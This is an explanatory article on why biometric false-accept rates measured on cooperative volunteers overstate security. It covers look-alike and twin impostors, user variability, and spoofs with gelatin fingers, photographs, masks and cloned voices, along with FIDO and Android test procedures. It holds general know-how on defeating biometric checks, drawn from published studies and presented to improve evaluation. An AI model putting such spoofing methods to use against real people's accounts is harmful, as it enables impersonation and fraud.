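# How far accuracy measured on cooperative users reflects the security of biometric and AI systems

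## What a reported biometric error rate measures

Biometric systems recognise people by their bodies or behaviour. Phones unlock with their owner's fingerprint, border gates compare a traveller's face with a passport photograph, and researchers have also tried using gait, typing rhythm and brainwaves. Most of these systems perform verification, in which someone claims to be a particular person and the system accepts or rejects the claim.

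Makers usually describe the quality of a biometric system with two error rates, the rate at which it rejects the right person and the rate at which it accepts the wrong one. The second, called the false accept rate, often serves as the evidence for security. Testers measure it on cooperative users, who present their own trait as instructed and do not try to deceive the system. If a fingerprint sensor accepts one stranger in 50,000, a thief has a 1 in 50,000 chance only when pressing their own finger on the sensor. An attacker who brings a fake finger or a recording may do far better. Some AI systems raise the same problem. The reported accuracy of a detector of machine-written text, or of a filter that blocks dangerous requests, may also come from people who were not trying to get past it.

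### Scores and thresholds

When a user enrols, a sensor captures their finger, face or voice, and software extracts features from the capture and stores them as a template, also called a biometric reference. Later, when someone claims to be that user, the system takes a new sample, extracts its features in the same way, compares them with the template and computes a similarity score.

Unlike two entries of the same password, two captures of the same finger always differ a little, because the skin is drier or the angle has changed. The system therefore scores how similar they are and accepts any score above a threshold. Suppose a maker tests a face system on 1,000 samples from owners and 1,000 from strangers, with scores running from 0 to 100. At a threshold of 40, the system wrongly rejects 2 owners and wrongly accepts 90 strangers. At 55 it makes 20 errors of each kind, and at 70 it rejects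 110 owners and accepts 1 stranger. These numbers are invented, but with every matcher, raising the threshold reduces wrong acceptances and increases wrong rejections. The rate at which the two are equal, here 2 per cent, is called the equal error rate. Researchers like it because it lets them compare two algorithms quickly using one number. But products rarely run at that threshold, so the equal error rate seldom describes the error rates a customer will meet.

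Inuma, Otsuka and Imai (2009), in *Theoretical framework for constructing matching algorithms in biometric authentication systems*, wrote the rule down with distances, where a smaller number means a closer match. The system accepts a sample *s* against a record *t* if the distance *d*(*s*, *t*) is below the threshold τ. With *n* users, the rate of wrong matches is then an average over every pair of different people:

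$$\mathrm{FMR}(\tau)=\frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{u\neq v}P\big(d(s_u,t_v)<\tau\big)$$

Here *s<sub>u</sub>* is a fresh sample from person *u*, and *t<sub>v</sub>* is the stored record of person *v*. Loosening the threshold can raise the terms of the sum but never lower them, and it makes the system less likely to reject a genuine user. Every pair counts equally, so a few pairs of people with very similar biometrics have little effect on the average. Each *s<sub>u</sub>* is *u*'s own sample, so the formula doesn't account for samples that *u* made to look like *v*.

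The maker chooses the threshold, so it can reach almost any false accept rate if it is willing to reject legitimate users more often. A false accept rate is therefore incomplete without the false reject rate at the same threshold.

### Attempts and transactions

Inuma and colleagues call the quantity above the false acceptance rate. Its stricter name is false match rate (FMR), because it is the share of single comparisons between different people that the system wrongly calls a match. *Statistical Meta-Analysis of Presentation Attacks for Secure Multibiometric Systems* (2016) uses that term only for the performance of the matching algorithm. The false accept rate (FAR) describes the whole system and is counted per transaction.

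When a phone gets a bad reading, it prompts the user to try again. A transaction is the full set of one or more attempts that ends with the phone accepting or rejecting the user's claim. The FAR is the share of impostor transactions that the system wrongly accepts, and the false reject rate (FRR) is the share of genuine users' transactions that it wrongly rejects. If the FMR is 1 in 50,000 and a transaction allows three independent attempts, the FAR is 1 − (1 − 1/50,000)³, or about 1 in 16,700. Real attempts are not independent, since a stranger's finger that scored badly once will probably score badly again, so the true FAR should lie between 1 in 50,000 and 1 in 16,700. Extra attempts also make false rejects less likely, so the retry limit is another way to trade false accepts against false rejects.

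Papers and product sheets use these terms interchangeably, so a reader has to check which unit a reported rate refers to. A device may also allow several transactions in a row before it demands a PIN.

### Where the impostors come from

A standard FAR figure counts only zero-effort impostors, people who present their own unaltered trait and are compared with someone else's record. *Skilled Impostor Attacks Against Fingerprint Verification Systems And Its Remedy* (2015) gives the example of a bank that asks Alice for a card, a PIN and a fingerprint. Mallory obtains Alice's card and PIN, then uses her own finger at the cash machine. *Relations among Security Metrics for Template Protection Algorithms* (2012) defines the false match rate using the same kind of impostor, who holds the correct second factor and presents his own trait, and acknowledges that this adversary is very weak.

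In practice even Mallory takes no part in the test. The FIDO Alliance, an industry body that sets standards for logging in without passwords, also certifies biometric components. Its *FIDO Biometrics Requirements* (2025) sets out the procedure its laboratories follow. For the stricter certification levels, a laboratory recruits at least 245 test subjects. Separate fingers of one person may count as separate subjects, so 123 people can be enough. The lower levels need only 25 subjects. Each volunteer may practise, then enrols and carries out ten genuine transactions, trying to get in as themselves. The laboratory deliberately varies the lighting, pose and expression for faces, or the pressure, moisture and angle for fingers. It calculates the FRR from these live transactions, and the test equipment also saves the samples behind every decision.

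The laboratory calculates the FAR afterwards on a computer, and the volunteers need not be present. It uses the maker's matching software to compare each stored transaction with the records of the other volunteers, at the same threshold, and counts how often the software accepts. In a worked example in the requirements, 245 subjects with five transactions each give 245 × 5 × 244 = 298,900 comparisons between different people. This method is attractive because collecting that many live attempts would require every volunteer to try more than a thousand times to get in as somebody else.

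Every "impostor" transaction in the result is a recording of an honest person trying to be recognised as themselves, which the laboratory has compared with someone else's record. Under the requirements, laboratories should recruit volunteers who are "motivated to succeed" with the system, discourage anyone from misusing it because impostors could corrupt the data, and preferably avoid recruiting identical twins. These are good practices for measuring how often a system fails its customers, but they also exclude anyone who resembles an attacker.

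The international vocabulary standard that the FIDO Alliance reproduces notes that testers used to call such comparisons "impostor trials", and adds that they "do not accurately model operational system behaviour in the presence of impostors". Beside its FAR formula, the Alliance states that the metric provides no information about how a system would behave under a dedicated attack. Google's testing guide for phone makers, *Measure biometric unlock security*, describes FAR as useful but insufficient for judging resistance to targeted attacks. *Better Biometrics in Android P* (Mohan, 2018), which introduced Google's additional metrics, explains that FAR and FRR measure accuracy on random input and that neither takes an active attacker into account. Inuma and colleagues called the zero-effort assumption clearly far from reality, since anyone who wants to impersonate a user will try to present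 that user's trait or an imitation of it.

Some real intruders make no effort to fool the system. *Adversary Models for Mobile Device Authentication* (Mayrhofer, Mohan and Sigg, 2020) mentions the curious office colleague and the stranger who finds a misplaced phone, and for these two the false acceptance rate (FAR) is roughly the right measure. But most of the biometric proposals surveyed in the paper showed only that a method could work on a small group of people, and considered no attack scenario. One speaker-recognition system reached over 95 per cent accuracy with 17 subjects, and its evaluation included nobody who tried to break it. A keystroke study reported equal error rates but ignored attackers who could synthesise or replay someone's typing rhythm.

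Some evaluations still include only attackers who present their own biometrics, sometimes for defensible reasons. *Advancing Brainwave-Based Biometrics* (2025) does this on the ground that nobody can copy an EEG signal by looking over a person's shoulder. The choice is reasonable for the study's purpose, which is to test whether the signal stays reliable from one session to the next, but it leaves untested what happens if someone steals a recording.

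The false acceptance rate (FAR) describes only one kind of zero-effort attempt, in which impostors present their own trait and the target is a randomly chosen user. FIDIS, a European research network on identity, also listed attempts against a user whose stored record is known to be weak, or one who happens to resemble the impostor, such as a twin. An impostor who can pick the victim has a better chance of being accepted than the FAR.

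### Two meanings of "cooperative"

Engineers use "cooperative" to mean two easily confused things. It can mean that a person poses properly, by looking at the camera, holding still or laying the finger flat, or that the person is not trying to defeat the system. Slides from NIST, the US standards institute, include a classification of suspicious presentations that separates the two. It lists careless or poorly trained users who present a finger badly separately from people who do so to defeat the system, although the sensor may receive the same smudged image from both.

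The two kinds of non-cooperation raise different error rates. Poor posing mostly raises false rejects, because a blurred or tilted sample looks less like the stored record and usually less like anyone else's too. Deception raises false accepts, because the attacker tries to produce a sample that scores high against one chosen record. A test can therefore be demanding about pose but not about deception, as the FIDO Alliance procedure is. A manufacturer can truthfully advertise "testing under realistic conditions" after testing in bad light and with wet fingers, even if no one in the test tried to pass as somebody else.

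The rule about pose has exceptions. Android's guide warns that face and iris systems are typically more permissive when the face is at an acute angle to the camera, because designers allow for users who hold the phone low and tilt it up. Pose can also weaken security indirectly. If uncontrolled poses cause too many false rejects, the maker will be tempted to loosen the threshold, which lets in more strangers.

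An FAR test does not include presentation attacks or injection attacks. In a presentation attack, the attacker shows the sensor a fake or altered trait, such as a moulded finger, a photograph, a mask or a recording, to defeat the system. Presentation attack detection (PAD), also known as liveness detection, tries to distinguish such fakes from live, genuine presentations. In an injection attack, the attacker bypasses the sensor and feeds false images, video or sound into the system behind it, so the signs a detector relies on, such as the edge of a mask or the glare of a screen, may be absent.

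### Reading "1 in 50,000"

Apple's *Optic ID, Face ID, Touch ID, passcodes, and passwords* puts the probability that a random person in the population could unlock someone's device with Touch ID, its fingerprint reader, at less than 1 in 50,000. This figure applies only to a random person and only to Touch ID.

"A random person" here means a stranger who makes no effort to imitate the owner. If 50,000 such people each found a different lost iPhone and tried their own finger, fewer than one phone would open on average. That is reassuring for somebody worried about leaving a phone in a taxi, but the figure does not cover a thief who has lifted the owner's print from a glass. It may not cover relatives either. For Face ID, where the corresponding figure is less than 1 in 1 million, Apple warns that a false match is more likely with twins, with siblings who look like the user, and among children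 under 13.

The phrase "could unlock" doesn't specify how many chances a stranger gets. Apple's 1 in 50,000 figure applies to one enrolled finger. With five, the probability rises to as much as 1 in 10,000, as the formula 1 − (1 − FAR)<sup>B</sup> gives for B = 5 records. The phone also allows five failed matches before it requires the passcode, and Apple does not state whether its probability covers one touch or all five. If it covers one touch, a stranger with five independent tries at a phone with five enrolled fingers has about a 1 in 2,000 chance of unlocking it. Android's compatibility rules allow up to twenty failed matches before requiring the PIN, but only three for the two weaker classes of sensor.

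Under the FIDO Alliance scheme, a maker may attest to a rate of "less than 1 in 50,000" from its own data on 550 subjects. The independent laboratory has to establish only a rate of 1 in 10,000 at the stricter levels and 1 in 100 at the lower ones, then check that its results are consistent with the maker's figure. (One passage of the requirements assigns these limits to the levels differently, but the subject counts fit only this version.) At the lower levels the check is weak because 25 volunteers with ten transactions each yield 6,000 comparisons, too few to tell 1 in 50,000 from 1 in 10,000.

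A false acceptance rate (FAR) of 1 in 50,000 does not measure how often a sensor rejects its owner or accepts a fake. Android requires a FAR below 0.002 per cent, or 1 in 50,000, for all three of its classes of biometric sensor, but allows a spoof acceptance rate of up to 30 per cent in the weakest class and 7 per cent in the strongest. Two phones advertised with the same FAR can therefore differ fourfold in how often a fake unlocks them.

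## Testing with impostors who resemble or imitate the target

An intruder can be accepted more often than the false accept rate (FAR) suggests without using an artificial copy of the target's trait. They can borrow the driving licence of a cousin they resemble, or practise another person's signature. Liveness detection is useless against both because the face or hand belongs to a live person. Bustard, Carter and colleagues (2014), in *Measuring and mitigating targeted biometric impersonation*, point out that a look-alike shows no artificial trait that a machine or a human guard could notice. Only the matcher can tell the two people apart, and an ordinary FAR test gives little information about how well it does so because the test pairs strangers at random.

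### Strangers of the same age, sex and race

The US Department of Homeland Security measured part of this effect in 2025 in the Remote Identity Validation Rally, a test of commercial products. Banks and government offices often check identity online by asking the applicant to photograph a driving licence and take a selfie, then using software to compare the two faces. The Rally's first track tested only that comparison. (A later track tested liveness detection, and Biometric Update's *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable* describes wide differences between products.) Mobile ID World's *DHS RIVR Tests Selfie Verification and Liveness Detection on Consumer Smartphones* reports that the test included 16 systems, 1,632 volunteers and three models of phone.

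The department set a minimum standard of 0.05 per cent for the false match rate and a stricter goal of 0.01 per cent, with similar pairs of limits for false rejections and unreadable images. According to Biometric Update's *RIVR results show targeted selfie biometric spoof attacks divide the field*, ten of the 16 systems met every minimum and five met every goal. When the department looked only at impostors whose age, sex and race were similar to the licence holder's, the median system's false match rate was 11 times higher, and only seven of the 16 had acceptable rates.

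Shufti, an identity-checking company, has published counts for its own software. Fayyaz (2026), in *Shufti Recognised As A Top Performer in DHS RIVR 2025*, reports 146 false matches in about 7.9 million comparisons, or 1 in 54,000, and 50 in about 250,000 comparisons between similar people, or 1 in 5,000. The rate was about eleven times as high for similar people, almost exactly the same increase as for the median system. If the similar pairs belong to the larger set, as Fayyaz's description suggests, about 3 per cent of the comparisons produced a third of the false matches.

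Shufti's second result, 0.02 per cent, meets the minimum, but it is twice the 0.01 per cent that its competitor Paravision gives as the goal for similar impostors in *Only Vendor to Meet All Goals, Including Resistance to Look-Alike Fraud*. If Paravision's figure is right, Fayyaz is wrong to describe the result as within the Rally's goal. Paravision says that three systems met this goal and that only its own also met all the others. Both accounts are marketing, and the department hides vendors' names in its results, so a buyer can match a figure to a vendor only when the vendor chooses to reveal it.

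Paravision calls the similar impostors "look-alikes", which makes the test sound harder than it was, because two white men of 40 count as similar even if one has a thin face and the other a round one. If each of 1,632 selfies was compared with 1,631 other people's licences on three phones, the total would be 7.98 million comparisons, almost exactly what the vendors report. The impostors were therefore very probably honest selfies that the laboratory paired with other people's documents, as in the FIDO Alliance procedure.

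The Rally's predecessor, which had 1,633 volunteers, found a similar increase. Impostors of the same sex and race and a similar age raised false matches about tenfold, according to Biometric Update's *DHS selfie biometrics evaluation for remote IDV shows range in performance*. The test aimed for a false match rate of 1 in 10,000 from every system. Four of the 14 systems were at least three times more permissive than that against random impostors, and 10 were more permissive than expected against demographically similar ones. Yevgeniy Sirotin, one of the researchers, suggested that an operator without demographic data could aim for a false match rate ten times lower against random impostors.

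Testing on random pairs makes a matcher look better than it is because many of the pairs are easy to tell apart, such as a woman of 25 and a man of 70. NIST therefore advises testers to measure the false match rate on pairs of similar age, sex and ethnicity. If two makers both truthfully advertise a false match rate of 1 in 10,000, but one tested on random pairs and the other on similar pairs, the second product is probably about ten times harder for a stranger of the target's age, sex and race to get past.

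### Choosing the victim

A real impostor with a stack of stolen licences would go further and pick the face most like their own. For an attacker who chooses, the average that defines the false match rate shrinks to one term per attacker:

$$\mathrm{FAR}_{\text{targeted}}(\tau)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{u}P\big(d(s_u,t_{v^*(u)})<\tau\big)$$

Here *v\**(*u*) is the enrolled person whose record lies closest to *u*'s own biometrics, and the other symbols mean what they did before.

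Bustard and colleagues used photographs of 1,009 people to estimate how often impostors succeed when they target the person they most resemble. They gave the attacker half of each person's photographs and used the matcher to find the best target. They then compared the attacker with the target's remaining photographs, so that a chance resemblance in one picture would not count twice. At the threshold that gave an equal error rate of 17 per cent against random impostors, the false accept rate against these chosen impostors was 51 per cent. When they moved the threshold to balance false rejections against false acceptances of chosen impostors, both error rates were 28 per cent, which would make the system impractical.

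The choice of target matters more when there are more possible targets. The results roughly follow the curve 17.8 + 5.1 ln *N*, in per cent, where *N* is the number of possible targets. The curve gives about 18 per cent for one target, 30 per cent for ten and 53 per cent for a thousand. It is therefore harder to find a double among 30 office staff than in a national passport register.

These levels don't carry over to current products. Even in 2014, the algorithm was much weaker than the best commercial ones, and the attacker had the full photograph collection and the matcher. The threefold increase can't be applied either, since a rate that starts at 17 per cent can't rise more than sixfold. Shufti's counts give a rough upper limit for a modern system. If each Rally volunteer took one selfie per phone, there were about 4,900 selfies, and the 146 false matches involved at most 3 per cent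 of them. An attacker who searched all 1,632 licences for the best match would therefore have succeeded at most 3 per cent of the time, compared with once in 54,000 tries for one who picked a licence at random.

Investigators can create this situation without any attacker. Suppose a detective picks out a suspect for resembling a man on security footage, then runs the two faces through a matcher. The two were paired because they look alike, so a false match is much more likely than the advertised rate implies. Bustard and colleagues recommend the targeted rate as more realistic for such cases.

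### Twins

Identical twins are the extreme case of resemblance. Hanaoka, Ngan and colleagues (2022), in *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT)*, tested algorithms that companies and universities sent to NIST between 2019 and early 2022. They used 5,938 images of 698 pairs of twins, some of them portraits taken at twins festivals and others from immigration records. They set each algorithm's threshold so it wrongly matched 1 in 10,000 pairs of unrelated people of the same sex. The table gives the range of results on the festival portraits for five of the most accurate algorithms.

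| People compared | False match rate |
|---|---|
| Unrelated, same sex | 0.01% (by choice of threshold) |
| Fraternal twins, different sex | 2.9–16.2% |
| Fraternal twins, same sex | 78–85% |
| Identical twins | 99.5–99.6% |

Even brother-sister twins are at least 290 times more likely to match than unrelated pairs. Identical twins score about as high against each other as one person does against an earlier photograph of themselves, so any threshold strict enough to separate them would also reject far too many genuine users. A few algorithms had low false match rates on identical twins, but they also failed to recognise the same twin in two photographs. The sample was small and 85 per cent of the festival participants were white, but with false match rates this close to 100 per cent, a larger sample would hardly change the conclusion for identical twins.

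Better algorithms haven't helped to tell twins apart so far. Hanaoka and colleagues found that accuracy improved on ordinary mugshots but not on same-sex twins. In a June 2026 talk, *Face Recognition*, the NIST scientist Grother said that searches with leading algorithms succeed 100 per cent of the time when the photographs are good and recent, but still listed twins among the exceptions. *AHAN* (2026), which proposes a neural network designed for twins, acknowledges that no method fully solves the problem in all conditions.

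*Revisiting Face Recognition for Monozygotic Twins* (Zang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 openly available matchers on photographs of 80 pairs of celebrity twins. The matchers correctly judged whether two pictures showed the same person 73 to 77 per cent of the time, compared with about 97 per cent on standard test sets and 50 per cent for guessing. These results don't contradict the NIST figures, because the researchers picked the threshold that worked best on other twins, whereas NIST used one suited to the general population. They note that the same matcher could score 75 per cent on their test and still accept 99 per cent of twins in NIST's. The NIST figure is the relevant one for a phone or a border gate, which has one threshold for everybody.

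People can do better because they look for moles and scars. In an earlier experiment that Zang and colleagues describe, 25 volunteers with unlimited time distinguished twins with 93 per cent accuracy on average, and they often cited such marks when they were right. To test whether matchers also use these marks, Zang and colleagues erased one from one twin's photographs. The scores against the other twin barely changed, and the matcher scored the original and edited versions of a picture as nearly identical.

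Face matchers may have trouble telling twins apart for two reasons. Twins probably make up far less than 1 per cent of the people in the training photographs, so a matcher gains little from learning to use small marks. Developers also commonly flip training photographs from left to right, which teaches the matcher to ignore which side of the face a mole is on. Retraining one matcher without the flips raised its accuracy only to 78.6 per cent, and the improvement was not statistically significant.

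### When a person checks the match

Some organisations have staff review the software's decisions. Edakoth, Howard and colleagues (2026), in *Detection of false positives by human reviewers depends on the face recognition*, tested how well reviewers catch false matches. They ran four commercial algorithms on about nine million pairs of photographs of different people, excluding twins, and sorted the false matches by the strictest threshold each had passed. The loosest band held pairs that passed only at a false match rate between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000, and the strictest held pairs that still passed at 1 in 100,000.

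Each of 801 untrained volunteers then judged 12 pairs from one algorithm, nine of different people and three of the same person. The volunteers caught some of the false matches, but fewer in the stricter bands. A strict threshold admits only pairs of very similar faces, which are probably also hard for people to tell apart. The researchers deliberately made the task difficult by using the highest-scoring pairs in each band, and trained examiners would probably do better. Still, an operator can't estimate the combined error rate by multiplying the software's rate by the reviewer's average rate, because the two tend to fail on the same faces. Reviewers also did better with some algorithms than with others, so the product with the lowest error rate on its own may not have the lowest rate when a person reviews its matches.

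### Imitating a voice, a signature or a typing rhythm

People can practise imitating another person's voice, handwriting or typing, but not their fingerprint. Android has a separate measure for such imitation, the impostor acceptance rate (IAR), which is the chance that a system accepts input meant to mimic a known good sample. To measure it for voice unlock, Android's guide has participants listen to a sample that the system accepts and then try to copy it. The guide asks for participants of different genders and with different accents, because a system may be more permissive with some accents than others. It also recommends testing on the actual device, since a voice model tuned in a silent chamber with several microphones behaves very differently with a single microphone in a noisy room.

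A voice system therefore has three acceptance rates, one for strangers speaking in their own voice, one for mimics and one for recordings. The guide doesn't require a separate mimicry test for fingerprints. For faces and irises, it treats the photograph test as sufficient.

The result of a mimicry test depends heavily on who the mimics are. Someone who tries to copy a sample immediately after hearing it does not adequately represent someone who rehearses for a week. The voice instructions set no practice time. In research on handwriting, Ballard, Lopresti and Monrose reported in 2007 that some people are much better forgers than others, that training makes them better still, and that some writers are easy targets. If a laboratory recruits forgers at random and reports their average success, the figure will understate the threat from a talented forger who picks an easy victim.

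Tey, Gupta and Gao did a similar experiment with typing rhythm in 2013. Their software showed participants how their keystroke timings differed from the victim's, so that they could correct them and try again. With this feedback, participants learned to pass as the victim far more often than an ordinary impostor would. This training requires a record of the victim's timings, so the result applies to attackers who have already stolen that data, perhaps with malicious software on the victim's computer.

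### Weak users behind a good average

Differences between users affect error rates even when nobody imitates anybody. Bustard and colleagues summarise the four types into which Doddington and colleagues sorted the users of a speaker recognition system in 1998. Sheep have normal performance. Goats are difficult to recognise, which raises the false reject rate. Lambs are easy to impersonate and wolves are good at impersonating others, and both raise the false accept rate.

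Suppose a system has 1,000 users. A random stranger has a 1 in 100,000 chance of matching each of 990 sheep and a 1 in 1,000 chance of matching each of 10 lambs. The average is

$$\frac{990\times 0.00001+10\times 0.001}{1000}\approx 0.00002$$

or about 1 in 50,000, the rate that phone makers advertise. Half of all false matches fall on 1 per cent of the users, and an intruder who knows who they are has fifty times the advertised chance. The lambs themselves have no way of knowing that the advertised rate doesn't apply to them. An attacker may also create a lamb, by enrolling a person or a synthetic sample that resembles many people, so that impostors can later claim that identity. (Inputs computed to match many users' records are the artificial equivalent of a wolf.)

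Whole groups, like the individual users called lambs, can be unusually easy to match falsely. Grother reports false match rates for one commercial algorithm on men aged 20 to 35, at a single threshold with a nominal rate of about 1 in 33,000. Pairs of men born in Poland matched falsely about once in 24,000 comparisons, and pairs born in Vietnam about once in 1,600. Pairs with one man born in Poland and the other in Ghana matched about once in a million comparisons or less. Random pairing would include many such cross-regional pairs, so the average would hide the higher risk to a Vietnamese user from someone of his own background.

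The same talk shows that false matches and false rejections both rise as the head turns away from the camera, and that false matches appear when the images have very low resolution. An intruder can turn away or hold the phone badly on purpose, so the false match rate measured on good images in a laboratory may be too low even for an intruder who presents only their own face.

Bustard and colleagues proposed a partial remedy, which adjusts the score separately for each enrolled user. The operator first measures the scores that other people get against that user's record, and takes their mean μ and standard deviation σ. The system then replaces a raw similarity score *s* with

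$$z=\frac{s-\mu}{\sigma}$$

Suppose other people score 40 on average against the record of a lamb (a user who is easy to impersonate) and 30 against that of a sheep (a typical user), with a standard deviation of 10 for both. A raw score of 70 is 3 standard deviations above the mean for the lamb and 4 for the sheep, so a threshold of 3.5 would reject the first claim and accept the second. In the experiment, adjusting scores this way made chosen impostors less successful without reducing accuracy against random ones.

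Score normalization does much less for a user who resembles one particular person. If a user has an identical twin but looks quite unlike everyone else, the user's μ and σ are ordinary and the twin's high score stays high. A population made up entirely of twin pairs could have no lambs and a low false match rate, yet almost every user would have one person who could get in as them.

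## Testing with fake fingers, photographs, masks and recordings

An attacker who does not resemble the target and cannot imitate them may still be able to mount a presentation attack with a copy of the target's trait. To measure this risk, testers make fakes of enrolled people's traits, present them to the complete system and count how many it accepts. They group the fakes by kind and production method into attack species, such as gelatin fingers or printed photographs.

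The resulting percentage has several names. Android's guide calls it the spoof acceptance rate (SAR). The FIDO Alliance uses the term from the international standard, impostor attack presentation accept rate (IAPAR), and older documents have "match" in place of "accept". All these names describe the whole system. A fake counts as a success only if it gets past the liveness detector, where there is one, and also scores high enough against the target's record. (Liveness detectors have error rates of their own, which leave out the matcher.)

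### Gelatin fingers

Matsumoto and colleagues (2002), in *Impact of Artificial "Gummy" Fingers on Fingerprint Systems*, tested 11 fingerprint devices with artificial fingers made from gelatin, a cheap cooking ingredient. The devices had either optical sensors, which take a picture of the ridges, or capacitive sensors, which detect them electrically. The researchers copied the ridges either by pressing live fingers into a mould or by processing images of prints left on glass. All 11 devices accepted the gelatin fingers, at what the researchers called "extremely high rates". Copying prints from glass is the more worrying method, because an attacker can do it without the owner's knowledge.

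A gelatin finger carries the owner's ridge pattern, so a good matcher should give it a high score. These results therefore did not show that the makers had misreported their false accept rates (FAR). To reject the fake, a device needs a separate check that the finger is alive. Matsumoto and colleagues found such "live and well" checks described in patents, but makers usually didn't tell customers whether their products contained them. A buyer in 2002 could not have learned how two readers handled fakes by comparing their FARs.

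Bruce Schneier, the security specialist whose newsletter first reported the study, stressed that the attack took about $10 of ingredients and the equivalent of a home kitchen. The industry replied that it was harder than it looked. In a press story reposted by the mailing list Information Security News, Vance Bjorn of the fingerprint company Digital Persona called it "a fairly elaborate process which worked in a lab environment" and added that makers had many possible countermeasures. Schneier and Bjorn disagreed about how much skill it takes to make a fake, which an acceptance rate doesn't measure. Bjorn's point about countermeasures is easier to check, because a laboratory can repeat the attack on a product that has them.

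Laboratories now routinely test biometric devices with fakes. In January 2025 a fingerprint reader from the Taiwanese company Elan passed the FIDO Alliance's tests at Level 2. Biometric Update's *Elan gets Level 2 FIDO Biometric Component Certification from Fime* gives its FAR as 0 per cent, its false reject rate (FRR) as 3.6 per cent and its IAPAR as below 1 per cent in 2,100 transactions. Fewer than 21 attempts with fakes therefore succeeded, a much lower proportion than in 2002.

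The test behind these figures is too small to show that the reader rejects fakes almost as reliably as it rejects strangers. By the Alliance's own statistics, if the 25-subject test required for Level 2 finds no false accepts, it shows only that the FAR is probably below 0.54 per cent. The true rate could be 1 in 500 or 1 in 500,000. The laboratory also has to send the maker its recipes for the fakes well before the test, so Elan had the chance to prepare for the fakes used to measure the IAPAR.

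### Photographs and videos of a face

A better comparison needs both rates from the same system at the same threshold. Chingovska, Anjos and Marcel (2014), in *Biometrics Evaluation under Spoofing Attacks*, provide one for four face matchers, none of which had liveness detection at this stage. They used video recordings of 50 people, some showing the real person and others showing a printed photograph, a photograph on a screen or a video on a screen. They set each threshold at the point of equal error, using separate recordings, and then ran the fakes through the matcher at that threshold. The names in the table abbreviate the matching methods.

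| Matcher | Strangers accepted (FAR) | Genuine users rejected (FRR) | Fakes accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GMM | 0.05% | 0.24% | 91.5% |
| LGBPHS | 1.47% | 2.13% | 88.5% |
| GJet | 0.28% | 0.24% | 95.0% |
| ISV | 0.00% | 0.17% | 92.6% |

The results in the first two columns look excellent, but every matcher accepted about nine in ten fakes. LGBPHS, the matcher with the worst FAR, accepted the fewest. With only four systems this may be chance, but a matcher that is better at recognising a person across different pictures should also be better at recognising that person in a printed picture.

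The false acceptance rate (FAR) also did not predict how many fakes a system would accept. LGBPHS had a FAR about 30 times that of GMM, yet the two accepted fakes at nearly the same rate.

Whether raising the threshold stops fakes depends on how they score, and Chingovska and colleagues sort attacks on this basis. Fakes that score no better than strangers are harmless. A stricter threshold can stop those that score between strangers and genuine users, though it will also reject more genuine users. No threshold can separate the real person from fakes that score similarly. Some fakes may even score higher than the real person, which could happen if the attacker has a picture very like the one the system stored at enrolment.

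Most of the fakes in this experiment scored slightly below genuine users or among them. When the researchers reset the thresholds to account for fakes, the average of the false accept and false reject rates rose to as much as 25 per cent, which is too high for banks or phone makers.

Adding liveness detection worked much better. The researchers combined each matcher's score with scores from three detectors. One examined the image's texture, another how the texture changed over time, and the third whether the face and background moved together, as they do when somebody holds up a photograph. The combined systems accepted at most 6 per cent of the fakes, even at thresholds chosen without regard to attacks.

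Adding the detectors also made recognition less accurate for honest users. For ISV, the matcher that did best after the addition, the average of FAR and FRR when nobody attacked was 0.08 per cent without the detectors and at least 0.8 per cent with them.

The researchers measured the 6 per cent on kinds of fake they had also used to tune the detectors, and both the matchers and the detectors are old. Kévin Carta, who runs a French testing laboratory, said in October 2026 that the best current products detect screens very well, according to Biometric Update's *QTSPs face end-2026 deadline for biometric attack testing under eIDAS*. The 90 per cent in the table is therefore not a forecast for a new phone. It does show what an accurate matcher accepts when nothing else protects it, and the matcher's FAR is a poor measure of this.

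### Copied voices

Many voice systems, such as those banks use to identify callers, ask for a different phrase each time, so a recording of one old phrase may be useless and the attacker needs a copy of the voice that can say anything. According to the University of Waterloo's *How secure are voice authentication systems really?*, software can produce a convincing copy from as little as five minutes of recorded speech. Makers responded by adding spoofing countermeasures, which judge whether a person or a machine produced the sound. They serve the same purpose as liveness detection on a phone.

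Kassis and Hengartner, in *Breaking Security-Critical Voice Authentication* (2023), attacked the countermeasure by altering computer-generated speech so that it would pass as human while still matching the victim. GlobalSpec's *Waterloo team breaks voice authentication within six tries* reports that a single four-second attack on Amazon Connect, a call-centre service, succeeded 10 per cent of the time, and that the rate passed 40 per cent in under 30 seconds. The University of Waterloo reports a 99 per cent success rate after six attempts against some less sophisticated systems.

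All the systems under attack had a countermeasure, so a customer can infer little about a product's protection from the fact that it has one. Test results also depend on the kind of fake used. Under Android's guide, testers measure the spoof acceptance rate (SAR) of voice unlock with recordings of the target's voice. A product could do well on that test and still accept speech that someone has processed to get past its countermeasure.

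### How Android measures spoof acceptance

A tester who wants a low spoof acceptance rate (SAR) can easily get one by making bad fakes or holding good ones at the wrong angle. Much of Android's test procedure exists to prevent this.

The tester first chooses which types of fake, called species, to use. For faces, the guide lists printed photographs, photographs and videos shown on a screen, and 3D-printed masks. For irises, it lists photographs and videos that show the eye clearly, and prosthetic eyes. For fingerprints, the materials depend on whether the sensor is optical, capacitive or ultrasonic, but the guide recommends gelatin for all three, more than twenty years after Matsumoto and colleagues used it. The guide also asks for targets of different sexes, ages and ethnic groups, because a system may be much easier to fool with copies of some people than of others.

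The tester then has to show that each species is valid, meaning that it would pass as the target if the system's liveness detection were absent or switched off. If half of a laboratory's fake fingers are too blurred to match anybody, the system will reject them whether or not it detects that they are fake, and the measured SAR will be about half what good fakes would have produced. The guide treats all tests with an invalid species as invalid.

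Research data can have the same fault. Biometrics professor Stephanie Schuckers found that in most benchmark collections of face-swap fakes, the faces didn't match the people they were supposed to imitate, according to Biometric Update's *FIDO testing experts address deepfake threat and biometrics certification changes* (2026). A detector that catches those fakes is catching attacks that the matcher might have rejected anyway.

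The FIDO Alliance also requires a validity check but lets laboratories choose the method. They may, for example, compute a quality score for the image a fake finger produces. A clear image is easier to match, but a quality score doesn't show that the image matches the right person.

For faces and irises, the next step is calibration, a search for the position in which the fake works best. The tester starts with the fake directly in front of the phone, 20 to 80 centimetres away, and moves it up and down in steps of 10 degrees until it leaves the camera's view, recording every position that unlocks the phone. The tester then repeats this vertical sweep at 10-degree steps to both sides. The real test uses the position that unlocked the phone most reliably. Each species gets its own position, since a mask and a flat photograph may work best at different angles. Testers also vary the lighting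 and the way they present the fake. They do this because an attacker can move the fake around too, and the SAR is meant to describe the system at its weakest point.

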